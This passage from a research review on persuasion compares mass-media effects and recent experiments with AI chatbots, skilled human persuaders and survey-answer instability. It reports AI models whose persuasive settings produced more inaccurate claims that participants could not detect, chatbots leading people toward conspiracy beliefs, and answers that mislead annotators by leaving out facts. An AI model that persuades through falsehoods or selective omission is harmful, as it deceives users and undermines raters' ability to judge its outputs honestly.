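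The most disputed case is Rwanda, where the station RTLM called for violence against the Tutsi minority during the 1994 genocide. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) compared villages that could receive the station with villages where hills blocked the signal, and measured participation by the number of people later prosecuted for violence. It attributes about 51,000 perpetrators, or roughly 10% of the total, to the broadcasts. Much of the militia violence occurred because broadcasts heard in one village increased participation in others nearby.

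Other researchers doubt that the station mattered so much. Scott Straus (2007), in *What Is the Relationship between Hate Radio and Violence?*, examined the content of the broadcasts, where and when people could hear them, and how perpetrators explained their actions. Straus concluded that radio was not a primary cause of the genocide and had an effect only in combination with other pressures. Gordon Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, criticized the use of signal coverage to measure exposure and argued that researchers should also use qualitative evidence about who listened.

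The disagreement is partly about emphasis, since a station responsible for a tenth of the violence would not be its primary cause. Danning's objection is more serious for the estimate, because many rural Rwandans had no radio, so a map of the signal may not show accurately who listened.

Even if the 10% figure is right, it does not measure persuasion alone. Someone might join an attack because a broadcast changed their opinion of Tutsis, because it convinced them that the authorities would not punish killers, or because armed neighbours who had heard it pressured them. Only the first closely resembles changing one's mind about a candidate or an answer.

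### Randomized changes in what people read and watch

Natural experiments leave researchers unsure who listened. They may also exaggerate the typical effect, because researchers who find no effect may be less likely to publish. Randomized trials can reduce both problems, but they are rare and usually last weeks or months rather than years.

In 2005, Gerber, Karlan and Bergan gave some households near Washington a free newspaper subscription before Virginia's election for governor. A survey afterwards found that 36.3% of people who received the *Washington Post* had voted for the Democrat, compared with 29.1% of the control group. DellaVigna and Kaplan calculate a persuasion rate of 10.9% from this result, assuming that everyone who received the newspaper read it.

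But the conservative *Washington Times* also appeared to increase support for the Democrat, though this effect was not statistically significant. This gives little support to the idea that a newspaper's slant moves readers' views toward its own. Readers may instead have learned about events that reflected badly on Republicans, which both newspapers would have covered. In a Florida trial, Jerit and colleagues gave people a free Sunday newspaper and found almost no effect on most political opinions.

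Broockman and Kalla (2025) tested a much larger change in *Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*. They used viewing records to recruit regular Fox News viewers, most of them strong Republicans, and randomly chose some to watch CNN instead during September 2020. They paid these viewers $15 an hour to watch up to seven hours a week, and quizzed them to check that they had watched.

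The viewers learned about subjects that CNN covered and Fox News mostly ignored, and their opinions on them became more moderate. For example, they were about 5 points more likely than the control group to believe that some people suffered from long COVID, and about 7 points more likely to support voting by mail. They were also less worried that electing Joe Biden would lead to more shootings of police officers. Their earlier choice of news had therefore kept their views further from those of other Americans than they would have been otherwise.

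These effects are modest for up to 28 hours of television, and most had faded two months later, after the payments ended and people returned to their usual viewing. The experiment showed that strong partisans will absorb unwelcome information from a source they would not normally choose, as most of the experiments on factual corrections had also found, but a month of CNN did not turn committed Republicans into Democrats.

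In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) followed about 1,800 university students in Beijing for 18 months and gave some of them a free tool to get around China's internet censorship. Nearly half of those who received the tool did not use it, and almost none of those who did use it spent time on blocked foreign news sites. Access without payment for using it therefore had little effect on what students knew or believed.

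Some students also received encouragement to visit foreign news sites, including rewards for answering quizzes about the news there. They kept reading these sites after the encouragement ended. They became better informed and more sceptical of the government, and their economic beliefs and plans changed too. They told other students some of what they had learned, but not enough for it to spread widely.

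Access without encouragement barely changed the formula's eT, the share of people exposed. The second stage shows that foreign news could influence Chinese students, but a vote or opinion survey after the first stage would have found almost no effect. The near-zero average effects of many political messages could similarly hide larger effects on the few people who pay attention, although this cannot explain why canvassers' conversations failed even when they took place.

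### Why sustained media can have larger effects

Some of these effects are several times larger than the average effect of campaign contact in a general election, which is close to zero. The most obvious difference is how much people watch, read or hear. A canvasser usually talks to a voter for a few minutes. In Martin and Yurukoglu's model, people watched an average of about an hour of Fox News a week in 2008, which would add up to about 200 hours between presidential elections.

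Heavy exposure alone is not enough to produce large effects. The Acronym advertisements appeared on each person's screen hundreds of times and barely changed turnout, and Kalla's quiet chatbot moved opinion by only 1 point in eight weeks. One reason may be that a news channel reports something new every day, while an advertising campaign mostly repeats itself. Under the updating formula, only new information should keep changing people's views.

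Trust probably also matters. In Ukraine and Nazi Germany, broadcasts worked best on people who were already sympathetic to the message. *How biased media generate support for the ruling authorities*, a survey study of Russians, found that people who considered biased news credible judged the authorities more favourably, while how often they saw such news made no significant difference. This evidence is weaker because supporting a government may lead people to trust its news.

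People do not seem to need to trust a source to learn new information from it. The Fox News viewers in Broockman and Kalla's experiment had little reason to trust CNN, yet they learned from it on factual questions such as whether long COVID exists. The message that met resistance in Ukraine touched directly on national loyalty.

A dominant source may also face little rebuttal. DellaVigna and Kaplan found that Fox News had a smaller effect in towns with more cable channels, as one would expect if competing sources weaken each other. The Nazi government removed its rivals from the air. NTV, by contrast, supplied the rebuttal to government television, and its large effect suggests that the other channels had been leaving out a lot.

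Editors can also influence people by choosing which facts to report, without saying anything false. Broockman and Kalla call this "partisan coverage filtering". A viewer who hears every day about violent protests and rarely about deaths from COVID-19 may reasonably conclude that protests are the bigger problem. Mercier's "open vigilance" gives less protection here, because people can check a claim against what they know but cannot easily notice an omitted fact.

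A weak response to one message is therefore a poor guide to the effect of relying on a single source for years. But even sustained exposure has limits. The largest effects on votes were in places where people knew little about a party or had few independent sources, and propaganda sometimes strengthened opposition among people who already disliked the message.

Someone who uses one AI system every day for news and advice could spend as much time with it as a regular viewer spends with a television channel. Whether it would change their views as much depends on whether they trust it, hear from other sources and ask it about the subject. An annotator reading a single answer gets much less exposure, but the choice of facts in that answer can still influence them. If it recommends a medicine and leaves out a serious side effect, every sentence may be true, and an annotator who does not know about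 the side effect has no reason to object.

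## AI persuasion compared with campaigns and skilled people

If audiences set the limit on persuasion, a highly skilled persuader should have no more effect than an ordinary one. Comparing campaigns or television channels is a poor test of this, because they differ in reach, trust and subject as well as skill. Since 2025, several large experiments have compared AI systems with each other and with people while keeping the audience and topics largely the same.

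### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, in which 19 language models argued for positions on 707 political issues. Participants could collect their payment after two exchanges, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

Conversations were more persuasive than a single message. A 200-word message from OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and talking to the same model moved it by about 3 points more. Argyle and colleagues had found no clear benefit from interaction, but their study was smaller.

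Other changes also made conversations more persuasive.

| Change | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in initial training | 1.6 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Reward model that picks the most persuasive reply (openly available models) | 2.3 |
| Reward model that picks the most persuasive reply (leading commercial models) | 0.6 |
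| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the user | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o are probably the same size, so the difference between them presumably comes from how OpenAI trained them after the initial stage. That difference is larger than the 3.2-point gain the researchers would expect from 100 times as much computing power. Personalization added little, even when the model had the user's age, party and reasons for their opinion.

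The researchers also estimated that a system combining the best settings would move opinion by 15.9 points on average, compared with 9.4 for the average setting they tested. Among people who initially disagreed, the estimate was 26.1 points.

Settings that made the models more persuasive usually made their claims less accurate. Fact-checks rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate overall. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. With the most persuasive combination of settings, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, nearly twice the usual share.

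The false claims may have been a by-product of making so many claims, rather than the reason people changed their minds. When the researchers told one model to make up information, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive.

### Candidates and ballot measures

These experiments were mostly about policies, while the campaign experiments that found no effect were about candidates. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chatbots could persuade voters about candidates in three national elections and about a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize some psychedelic drugs. According to Nature Asia (2025), the participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

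In the American experiment, a chatbot argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Participants then rated which candidate they preferred on a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows how much ratings differed between people who talked to opposing chatbots. The Canadian and Polish figures come from chatbots that were free to use facts and tailor their arguments.

| Vote | Gap between groups (points) |
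|---|---|
| US president, 2024 | 2.9 |
| Canadian federal election, 2025 | 10.0 |
| Polish president, 2025 | 9.9 |
| Psychedelics ballot measure, people without strong views | 22.7 |

These gaps are not directly comparable with the other effects in this section, because each compares two opposing persuaders instead of a persuader and a control group. If the pro-Harris and pro-Trump chatbots were equally effective, each moved preferences by only about 1.5 points.

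The ballot-measure experiment did use a control group for people with strong views. A chatbot raised support by 14.8 points among strong opponents and lowered it by 5.6 points among strong supporters. Only about 500 people took part, but the large effects are consistent with the field experiments, in which campaigns were also more persuasive on ballot measures than in general elections.

The updating account would predict smaller effects in the United States, where voters already knew a great deal about Trump, than in Canada, where Mark Carney had become prime minister only the month before the vote. But the countries differ in many other ways. The Canadian and Polish experiments took place in the last week or two before the vote, according to Science in Poland. Campaign contact usually has no effect that late. The chatbots may have done better because they had voters' full attention and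 the researchers measured the result immediately.

The American result is still larger than the usual effect of advertising. The pro-Harris chatbot raised the share of participants who intended to vote for Harris by 2.1 points, and the pro-Trump chatbot raised Trump's share by 1.4 points. In Hewitt and colleagues' archive, the average advertisement in the 2020 presidential race moved votes by 0.8 points.

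David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the shift was "not a huge effect" but was substantially bigger than he would expect from advertisements. Chen and colleagues object to such comparisons with earlier studies because the participants and settings were different.

The evidence that the American effect lasted is weak. More than a month later, Lin and colleagues checked whether the people whose preferences had shifted most after the conversation still showed that shift, and estimated that about a third of it remained. But whose preferences shifted most was not random, so something other than the chatbot may explain part of the link between the early and later shifts. A direct comparison of the two randomly assigned groups suggested that about a quarter of the effect on candidate preference remained, but this was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

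Vargiu and Nai (2025) point out in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that chatbots were more persuasive when discussing a candidate's policies than when discussing the candidate's personality. That is a little surprising if, as Lenz argues, voters rarely choose candidates for their policies. Perhaps policy arguments can change a stated preference for a few minutes without becoming the reason for someone's vote.

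### Chatbots and campaign videos

Testing chatbots and advertisements in the same experiment avoids the problem of comparing different studies. In one such test in 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet model was no more persuasive than campaign videos lasting 30 to 60 seconds.

Newer models did better in two experiments with 19,145 Americans, in which Chen and colleagues tested seven models on two policies. Conversations with the models raised support for cheaper college tuition for undocumented immigrants by 20.3 points on average, compared with 13.5 points for a video. Conversations about the minimum wage moved opinion by 13.6 points. The researchers didn't test a video on that policy, but they estimated from their earlier study that one would have moved opinion by 5.9 points.

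This comparison does not show whether the AI argued more skilfully than the people who made the videos, because the two methods also differed in length and format. The chatbot wrote 614 words in a typical conversation, while a one-minute video has time for perhaps 150 spoken words. Participants also had to read and reply to the chatbot's messages. A campaign choosing between the two methods can still reasonably compare them as they are.

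An ordinary campaign video raised support for a policy by 13.5 points, while campaign contact in general elections has about zero effect on votes. Replacing the video with an AI system added only another 7 points. So a large part of the gap between AI experiments and campaign experiments probably has little to do with AI. It may arise partly because this experiment used a survey and concerned a policy instead of a candidate.

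The persuader still made some difference. In the second experiment, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved opinion on the minimum wage by 16.7 points and xAI's Grok 4 by 10.7, although both talked to the same kinds of people for a similar number of exchanges. If the audience alone set the limit on persuasion, there would be no such gap unless Grok fell short of that limit.

### A contest with champion debaters

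The most direct comparison of AI with skilled people comes from Hackenburg and colleagues, who in 2026 reported four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, British participants discussed one of ten policy stances by text for about 14 minutes, without knowing whether they were talking to a person or an AI system. The AI systems included models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and were told to persuade by providing information.

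The researchers tried to give people a good chance of beating the AI. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and let them choose the issues. They paid the debaters for about eight hours of preparation and offered them the chance to win up to £1,000. For another group, they held a tournament among 1,154 ordinary people and kept roughly the best tenth.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
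|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI was more persuasive than people on all ten issues. Of the participants who initially opposed a stance, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to people. Some participants would have changed their answers anyway, so these figures are not persuasion rates. AI's advantage was only slightly smaller among people who knew more about the issue.

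The coaching lasted about eight hours. Debaters could practise against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's view, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Their persuasive effect rose by only about 1 point, which could be due to chance.

AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers made it write at human speed and length, with a difference of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Without those limits, it replied in under a second with 294 words on average, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The limited AI still seems to have done slightly better than the same debaters had before coaching, though that comparison spans two experiments.

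AI therefore had little or no advantage per word over a well-prepared expert, but it could write far more words. The rules may also have held the human experts back, because the experts could not paste in prepared text or start writing while they waited for a reply. They also did not know the people they were talking to. Canvassers usually work face to face, and a friend or doctor might be more persuasive than a stranger.

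### The number of factual claims

Hackenburg and colleagues think AI is more persuasive because it can fit more factual claims into a conversation. Researchers measure this amount of information, called claim density, by counting the statements a fact-checker could verify.

In the 2025 experiments, instructing the AI to provide information persuaded people more than seven other approaches, including telling stories and appealing to the listener's moral values. The persuasion effect was about 0.3 points larger for each extra claim.

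In the 2026 contest, limiting AI to human speed and length cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants' ratings fell most for how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were. Across groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive they were. After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, AI had no clear advantage over people.

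Lin and colleagues found something similar when they told chatbots not to use facts. The gap between the opposing groups shrank by more than half in both countries, by 5.9 points in Canada and 7.7 points in Poland.

The updating formula gives one reason why more claims might persuade people more, and why the effect should level off. Suppose someone's belief has a precision of 20, and they treat each claim as a separate message with a precision of 1. If the claims all point to a position 10 points away, 12 claims move the belief by 10 × 12/32, or about 3.8 points, and 37 claims move it by 10 × 37/57, or about 6.5 points. About three times as many claims therefore have less than twice the effect. More claims might also persuade because people take the number of claims as a rough sign of a strong case, or because they are more likely to come across one argument that convinces them.

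Chen and colleagues gave models the same information instructions that had worked in 2025 and found no overall benefit, which complicates this account. The instructions seemed to help Claude Sonnet 4.5 but reduced GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. Messages with more sources and numbers were hardly associated with opinion change, while suggestions of concrete action had the strongest association. That may be because chatbots suggest action to people who already seem to agree.

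None of these experiments changed only the number of claims. Limiting a chatbot to short, slow replies also left it less room to explain, and participants enjoyed talking to it less. Banning facts could make a chatbot worse in other ways. The amount of information probably explains much of AI's advantage in these conversations, but claim counts don't measure how much of that advantage comes from the facts themselves.

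In the 2026 contest, accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. Participants also could not tell when they were hearing falsehoods, since the share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation with their suspicion that their partner had lied (r = 0.05). Mercier argues that people demand good arguments before they change their minds. These participants may have demanded them, but they had little way of checking the facts in a plausible argument.

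### From opinions to actions

Changing a survey answer takes no effort, so a persuader might change opinions without affecting what people do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested this with real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to go to another website and enter their name and email address. Across two experiments with 14,779 British adults, conversations with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points.

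The chatbot versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that won the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in one experiment and 0.18 across eight in the other. These estimates are uncertain because there were few versions and their effects on signing were similar. But instructions to provide information differed consistently between the two outcomes, ranking among the best for changing opinions and last of the eight strategies for winning signatures. They still raised signing by 16.2 points. Helping people plan how they would act raised it somewhat more, and combining all the strategies raised it most, by 23.7 points.

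One reason is that opinions changed mainly among participants who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who did. Much of the effect on signing was therefore closer to getting supporters to vote than to winning over opponents. Campaign experiments show a similar split. In North Carolina, Working America's visits raised turnout without changing people's choices for president.

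In the last of the 2026 contest's four experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether AI and human persuaders could increase donations to Save the Children. Participants had a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence, and the canvassers increased it by about 7 pence. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI conversations nor those with canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

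Unlike the petition chatbots that used facts about the issue, this AI system used facts about what a donation could achieve, so the kind of information may matter when the aim is to get people to act. But giving away part of an unexpected pound is a small sacrifice, and the result is weak evidence about larger donations or votes.

### Conspiracy theories

Conspiracy beliefs are harder to change, since people often hold them despite years of public correction. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked participants to describe a theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time, then argued against that evidence. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was no smaller two months later.

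Most effects of political messages and fact-checks fade considerably by then. The AI's answers may have lasted because they addressed each person's own reasons, which a general fact-check cannot do. People may also have stopped looking for material that supported the theory.

Later studies suggest that chatbots' ability to reduce conspiracy beliefs does not depend on people trusting AI more than they trust each other. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* that the method also worked when participants thought they were talking to a person. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* describes a similar experiment with Claude Sonnet 4 and concludes that chatbots succeeded despite being seen as AI. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to theories about events that were still developing in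 *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*.

Chatbots can also lead undecided people towards false beliefs. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Unlike the debunking experiments, these used conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about, so the results don't show that chatbots could persuade people who firmly reject a theory.

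### Which limits these results concern

These experiments are most informative about the limit on a single exposure. AI was more persuasive than skilled people in text conversations, so those people had not reached the limit, but nobody knows what it is. AI systems in the 2026 contest moved opinion by about 13 or 14 points, compared with 11.8 for the more persuasive version of GPT-4o in the 2025 experiments. AI improved rapidly over that period, so such a modest gain could mean that short political conversations are approaching the limit. But the comparison is rough because the two sets of experiments used different issues and control groups.

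Annotators who compare finished answers usually do not have a long conversation with the system, so the closest figures are the 6 or 7 points for a 200-word message. This limit can vary with what people know about the persuader. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that teaching people a little about AI gives them some protection.

The limit on lasting change from one conversation seems to be much lower. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, between five and ten months after the political conversations, and 2,782 answered. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. AI's lead over the human persuaders had shrunk to 1.5 points.

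The experiments provide much less evidence about change across a whole population, because they didn't test whether a chatbot could get people's attention in the first place. Most people would probably not discuss policy with a chatbot for 14 minutes unless someone paid them.

Repeated conversations with the same person might have a larger lasting effect. If each one produced a lasting shift of 1.9 points and the effects added up, ten would move someone by 19 points, more than the initial effect of a single conversation. The true total would probably be smaller, because later conversations would repeat facts the person had already heard.

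## Survey answers constructed on the spot

In the 2026 contest between AI systems and human persuaders, most of AI's effect on political opinions faded within months. Participants may have forgotten what they read. Many of them may also have had no fixed opinion to begin with and based their answers on whatever was on their minds when the researchers asked. Such answers can change a lot even when people have changed their minds about very little.

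### Answers from people with no opinion

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse analysed interviews with Americans who had answered the same policy questions several times over four years. On a typical question, only about 65% of people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected if they had answered at random. Their party loyalties were far more stable.

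People's answers in the first interview predicted their answers in the third as well as their answers in the second did. If they had been gradually changing their minds, the first interview should have been the weaker predictor. Converse therefore proposed a "black-and-white" model, in which some people hold firm opinions that never change and everyone else answers at random. If 30% hold a firm opinion and 70% guess, then 30% plus half of 70%, or 65%, will take the same side twice, which matches Converse's figure of 13 in 20.

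The model almost perfectly fitted answers to a question about whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electricity. Converse estimated that fewer than 20% of the electorate had a real opinion on it. Researchers call an answer from someone who holds no opinion a non-attitude. The model fitted other questions less well, probably because a few people had genuinely changed their minds.

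People will even give opinions about laws that do not exist. In a study published in 1980, George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area about repealing the "1975 Public Affairs Act", a law the researchers had invented. About a third gave an opinion. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser got similar results with real laws that almost nobody had heard of. People seemed to work out from a law's name what it might do, so their answers were not pure guesses. An argument can sway people who are looking for clues in this way, which it could not do if they were answering at random.

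Many people will admit they have no opinion if the interviewer makes that easy. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, report that 38% of the least politically aware people in one survey gave no opinion when the question offered that option, compared with 4% when it didn't.

### Question order and wording

In a Cold War experiment, 37% of Americans were willing to let communist reporters work in the United States. The figure was 73% in another group, who were first asked whether the Soviet Union should admit American reporters, which most people favoured. When Schuman and Presser repeated the experiment in 1980, the gap was smaller but still about 20 points.

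Wording can matter as much as order. In a 1940 survey, 62% of Americans said the country should not allow public speeches against democracy, but only 46% said it should forbid them. The order of the answer options also affects which one people choose. Krosnick and Alwin noted in 1987 that researchers had catalogued many such effects but had no general theory to predict them.

The updating account of persuasion does not easily explain why answers moved by 36 points in the reporters experiment, because a question about American reporters contains no new facts about communist ones. The question probably reminded people of a principle they already held, that both countries should follow the same rule.

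### How people assemble an answer

Zaller and Feldman's theory explains both the unstable answers and the effects of question order. They call reasons for favouring one side of an issue "considerations", and assume that most people hold considerations on both sides of most issues. People answer a question by averaging the considerations that come to mind at that moment. Which ones come to mind depends partly on chance, but people are more likely to recall those they have thought about recently.

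One teacher Zaller and Feldman studied strongly favoured more government spending in May because schools were in crisis. A month later, the same teacher wanted spending cuts because government had grown too big, and did not mention schools. On Converse's account, the teacher might have had no opinion at all. Zaller and Feldman think the teacher had two real opinions and based each answer on a different one.

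Suppose someone has six considerations in favour of a policy and four against, and answers based on whichever one comes to mind first. They will say "for" 60% of the time. If they instead recall three at random and go with the majority, they will say "for" two-thirds of the time, so thinking of more considerations makes their answers more consistent.

If a message adds two considerations against the policy, the person has 6 on each side, and the chance of answering "for" from a single consideration falls from 60% to 50%. Someone who starts with 60 for and 40 against also says "for" 60% of the time, but the same two additions lower that only to 60/102, or 58.8%. A large store of considerations reduces a message's effect much as a precise prior belief does in Gerber and Green's formula.

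The immediate effect should be even larger, because people have just read the new considerations. The table assumes that while the new considerations are fresh, each is twice as likely to come to mind as each old one.

| Considerations before the message | Chance of "for" before | Immediately after | Once the message is no longer fresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 for, 4 against | 60.0% | 42.9% | 50.0% |
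| 60 for, 40 against | 60.0% | 57.7% | 58.8% |

In the first row, the effect shrinks from about 17 points to 10 even though the person remembers everything. Forgetting would shrink it further. Experiments that measure opinions minutes after a message therefore measure both a change in what people have stored and a temporary change in what comes to mind. Zaller and Feldman call the second "persuasion by framing". It can work without adding any considerations, as the question about American reporters did.

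The evidence for the theory comes partly from a 1987 survey in which interviewers asked people twice, a month apart, about job guarantees, government services and aid to black Americans. They asked some people what had gone through their minds as they answered, and between 36% and 48% of this group showed some ambivalence, depending on the issue. Among others, who had to talk through the issue before answering, about 75% showed some ambivalence.

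In the group that explained their answers afterwards, people whose remarks all favoured one side gave the same answer a month later 87% to 96% of the time. Those whose remarks were evenly divided did so only 50% to 59% of the time, though there were no more than 11 such people on any issue. Some people may also have made up reasons to justify the answer they had just given.

The remarks predicted stability only when Zaller and Feldman combined both interviews. Within one interview, people often mentioned just one side, as the teacher did, and seemed unaware that they also had reasons for the other. How sure someone sounds may therefore be a poor guide to how easily their answer will change.

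Roger Tourangeau and colleagues tested whose survey answers are affected by question order. Earlier questions shifted the answers of people who had mixed feelings about an issue but said it was very important to them. The shift averaged 19 points, ranging from 4 on abortion to 36 on defence spending. Other people's answers did not shift.

Making people think longer did not make their answers steadier, although the theory predicts that it should by bringing more considerations to mind. The answers of less politically aware people may even have become less stable. The comparison was not quite fair, because only the group that answered without extra thought could easily say they had no opinion, which removed many of the least certain people from that group. But the psychologist Timothy Wilson and colleagues had also found that explaining one's reasons can make stated preferences less reliable,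 perhaps because the reasons that are easiest to put into words are not the ones that usually guide people.

The results on framing are mixed too. In *Experimental Tests of the Question-Answering Model of the Mass Survey Response*, Zaller (1990) found that changing a question's framing shifted support on two of the four issues tested. In a later reassessment of his work, he acknowledged that the theory leaves out some attitudes that are harder to shape, including those of "issue publics", the minorities who follow a particular issue closely.

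### Preferences that depend on how people are asked

Psychologists reached a similar view by studying choices outside politics. Paul Slovic argued that people often do not have a complete ranking of their options and instead build a preference when they need one. That preference depends on which considerations come to mind at the time.

The best evidence is a pattern called preference reversal, which Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reported in 1971. They offered people pairs of bets, one with a good chance of a modest prize and the other with a small chance of a larger one. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. A likely reason is that naming a price draws attention to the size of the prize, while choosing draws attention to the chance of winning. Together the two answers imply that the person prefers each bet to the other, though neither answer is a mistake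 on its own.

Changing only the description has a similar effect. People choose differently when they hear that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when they hear it has a 10% mortality rate, although the two figures mean the same thing.

These effects differ from random answering. Someone could choose the safer bet every time yet price the riskier one higher every time, so a consistent answer does not prove that the person had a preference before being asked. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore propose four checks on the judgments of people who rate AI outputs. Three test whether a judgment stays the same when someone repeats the question, rewords it without changing its meaning, or changes the order of presentation. The fourth checks whether raters understand a criterion such as "helpful" in different ways.

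### Whether the questions are to blame

Other researchers think that most people have stable opinions and that surveys measure them badly. Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, estimated that vague questions and answer categories could account for nearly all the inconsistency in Converse's data. Alwin and Krosnick, in *The Reliability of Survey Attitude Measurement*, examined 96 attitude questions and found that reliability was linked to features of the questions. For example, questions with more answer options tended to be more reliable.

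If the problem is measurement error, averaging answers to several questions should reduce it. Suppose an answer equals a person's true opinion plus a random error, and that opinions and errors have the same variance across people. The correlation between two answers to the same question is then 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5. Averaging four questions about the same opinion cuts the variance of the error to a quarter, which raises the correlation between two such averages to 1/(1 + 1/4), or 0.8, even though people's opinions are no firmer.

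*The Strength of Issues* (Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder, 2008) used this method and concluded that most Americans have stable opinions, at least on broad areas such as economic policy. *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint* (Freeze and Montgomery, 2015) also argues that researchers have overstated how unstable public opinion is.

Zaller and Feldman object that "measurement error" is little more than a name for unexplained variation. Averaging answers to several questions cannot show whether the variation comes from measurement error, because averaging reduces random variation from any source. If the teacher answered ten questions about spending, the average would be steadier than a single answer even if each answer were constructed on the spot, since schools would come to mind for some questions and big government for others.

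Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019), in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"*, tried to separate the two explanations by comparing different people's answers to the same questions. They reasoned that a vague question should be about equally vague for everyone. Using an American survey from 1972 and 1976, they averaged across four economic questions and checked whether each person knew which presidential candidate was further to the left on each question.

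Among the 8% of the sample who knew this on all four issues, the correlation between the two years was 0.88. Among the 35% who did not know it on any, it was 0.36, even after averaging. Results from other American and British surveys were similar. Freeder and colleagues conclude that only about 20% to 40% of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues, and that these are mainly people who know their party's position and agree with it.

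This is good evidence that much of the instability lies in the opinions themselves. It isn't conclusive, because a question about health insurance may be vaguer to someone who has not followed the debate. The study also does not show whether people copied their party's position or learned it because they already cared about the issue. Either way, people who lack this cue give much less stable answers.

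The newest evidence challenges both sides. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, asked people the same question twice within one survey, with other questions in between. Most questions were a choice between two hypothetical candidates. On average across 53 surveys, 23% of people changed their answer within minutes. Improving the wording of four established questions made no clear difference, which counts against the view that bad questions are the main cause.

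Jenke and King also tested the role of considerations by showing some people the same introductory question both times, so that similar thoughts would be fresh in their minds. These people's answers were no more stable. This is evidence against the idea that changes in context cause most of the instability, but it doesn't rule out Zaller and Feldman's theory, in which chance also affects what people recall.

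Jenke and King think the main cause is the normal randomness in human decisions. In one experiment, they told people that candidate A had a three in four chance of being the better choice, then asked them to vote for four offices with the same odds. The best strategy is to pick A every time, but 45% of people mixed their choices. They had nothing to remember and little to misunderstand, although some may have spread their votes deliberately.

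The dispute has lasted partly because different theories can produce the same numbers. A person who gives one of two answers with probability p will change their answer between two askings with probability 2p(1 − p). A 23% rate of change could mean that 46% of people answer at random each time and the rest never change their answer. It could also mean that everyone has a usual answer and gives it 87% of the time. Asking a third time would not distinguish these cases, since in both about two-thirds of people would give the same answer all three times.

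### Who is easily moved, and when averaging helps

The theories agree that many answers are unstable, but they have different implications for persuasion.

| Explanation | Who should be easiest to move | What averaging does |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitudes | People with no opinion, if they look for clues instead of guessing | Random guesses cancel out, but they pull the result towards an even split |
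| Mixed considerations | People with few considerations, or with a close balance between the two sides | Removes chance differences in what people recall, but not a reminder that everyone received |
| Measurement error | Few people, because most have a stable opinion behind their answers | Recovers that opinion if the errors are random |

Suppose 20% of people have firm opinions, split 70 to 30 in favour, and the other 80% guess at random between the two answers. The survey will show 54% in favour, which puts the majority on the correct side but makes it look much narrower than it is among people with firm opinions.

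Averaging does not remove a bias that pushes everyone the same way. Suppose 1,000 people each have 6 considerations for a policy and 4 against, and each answers from one picked at random. About 600 will say "for", give or take 30. If they all first read a message that adds two considerations against, about 500 will say "for". Asking a million people would only make the estimate of 50% more precise. Asking several questions would not remove the bias either if the message affected all the answers.

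The measurement-error view gives some support to the idea that people are hard to persuade, but less than it might seem, because an opinion can stay the same for years if nobody argues against it. Researchers can infer from stability that a person has an opinion, but they need an experiment to measure how hard it is to change.

Someone comparing two AI answers on an unfamiliar subject may have almost no considerations of their own, so most of what comes to mind will be what they have just read in those answers.

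## How stable annotators' judgments are

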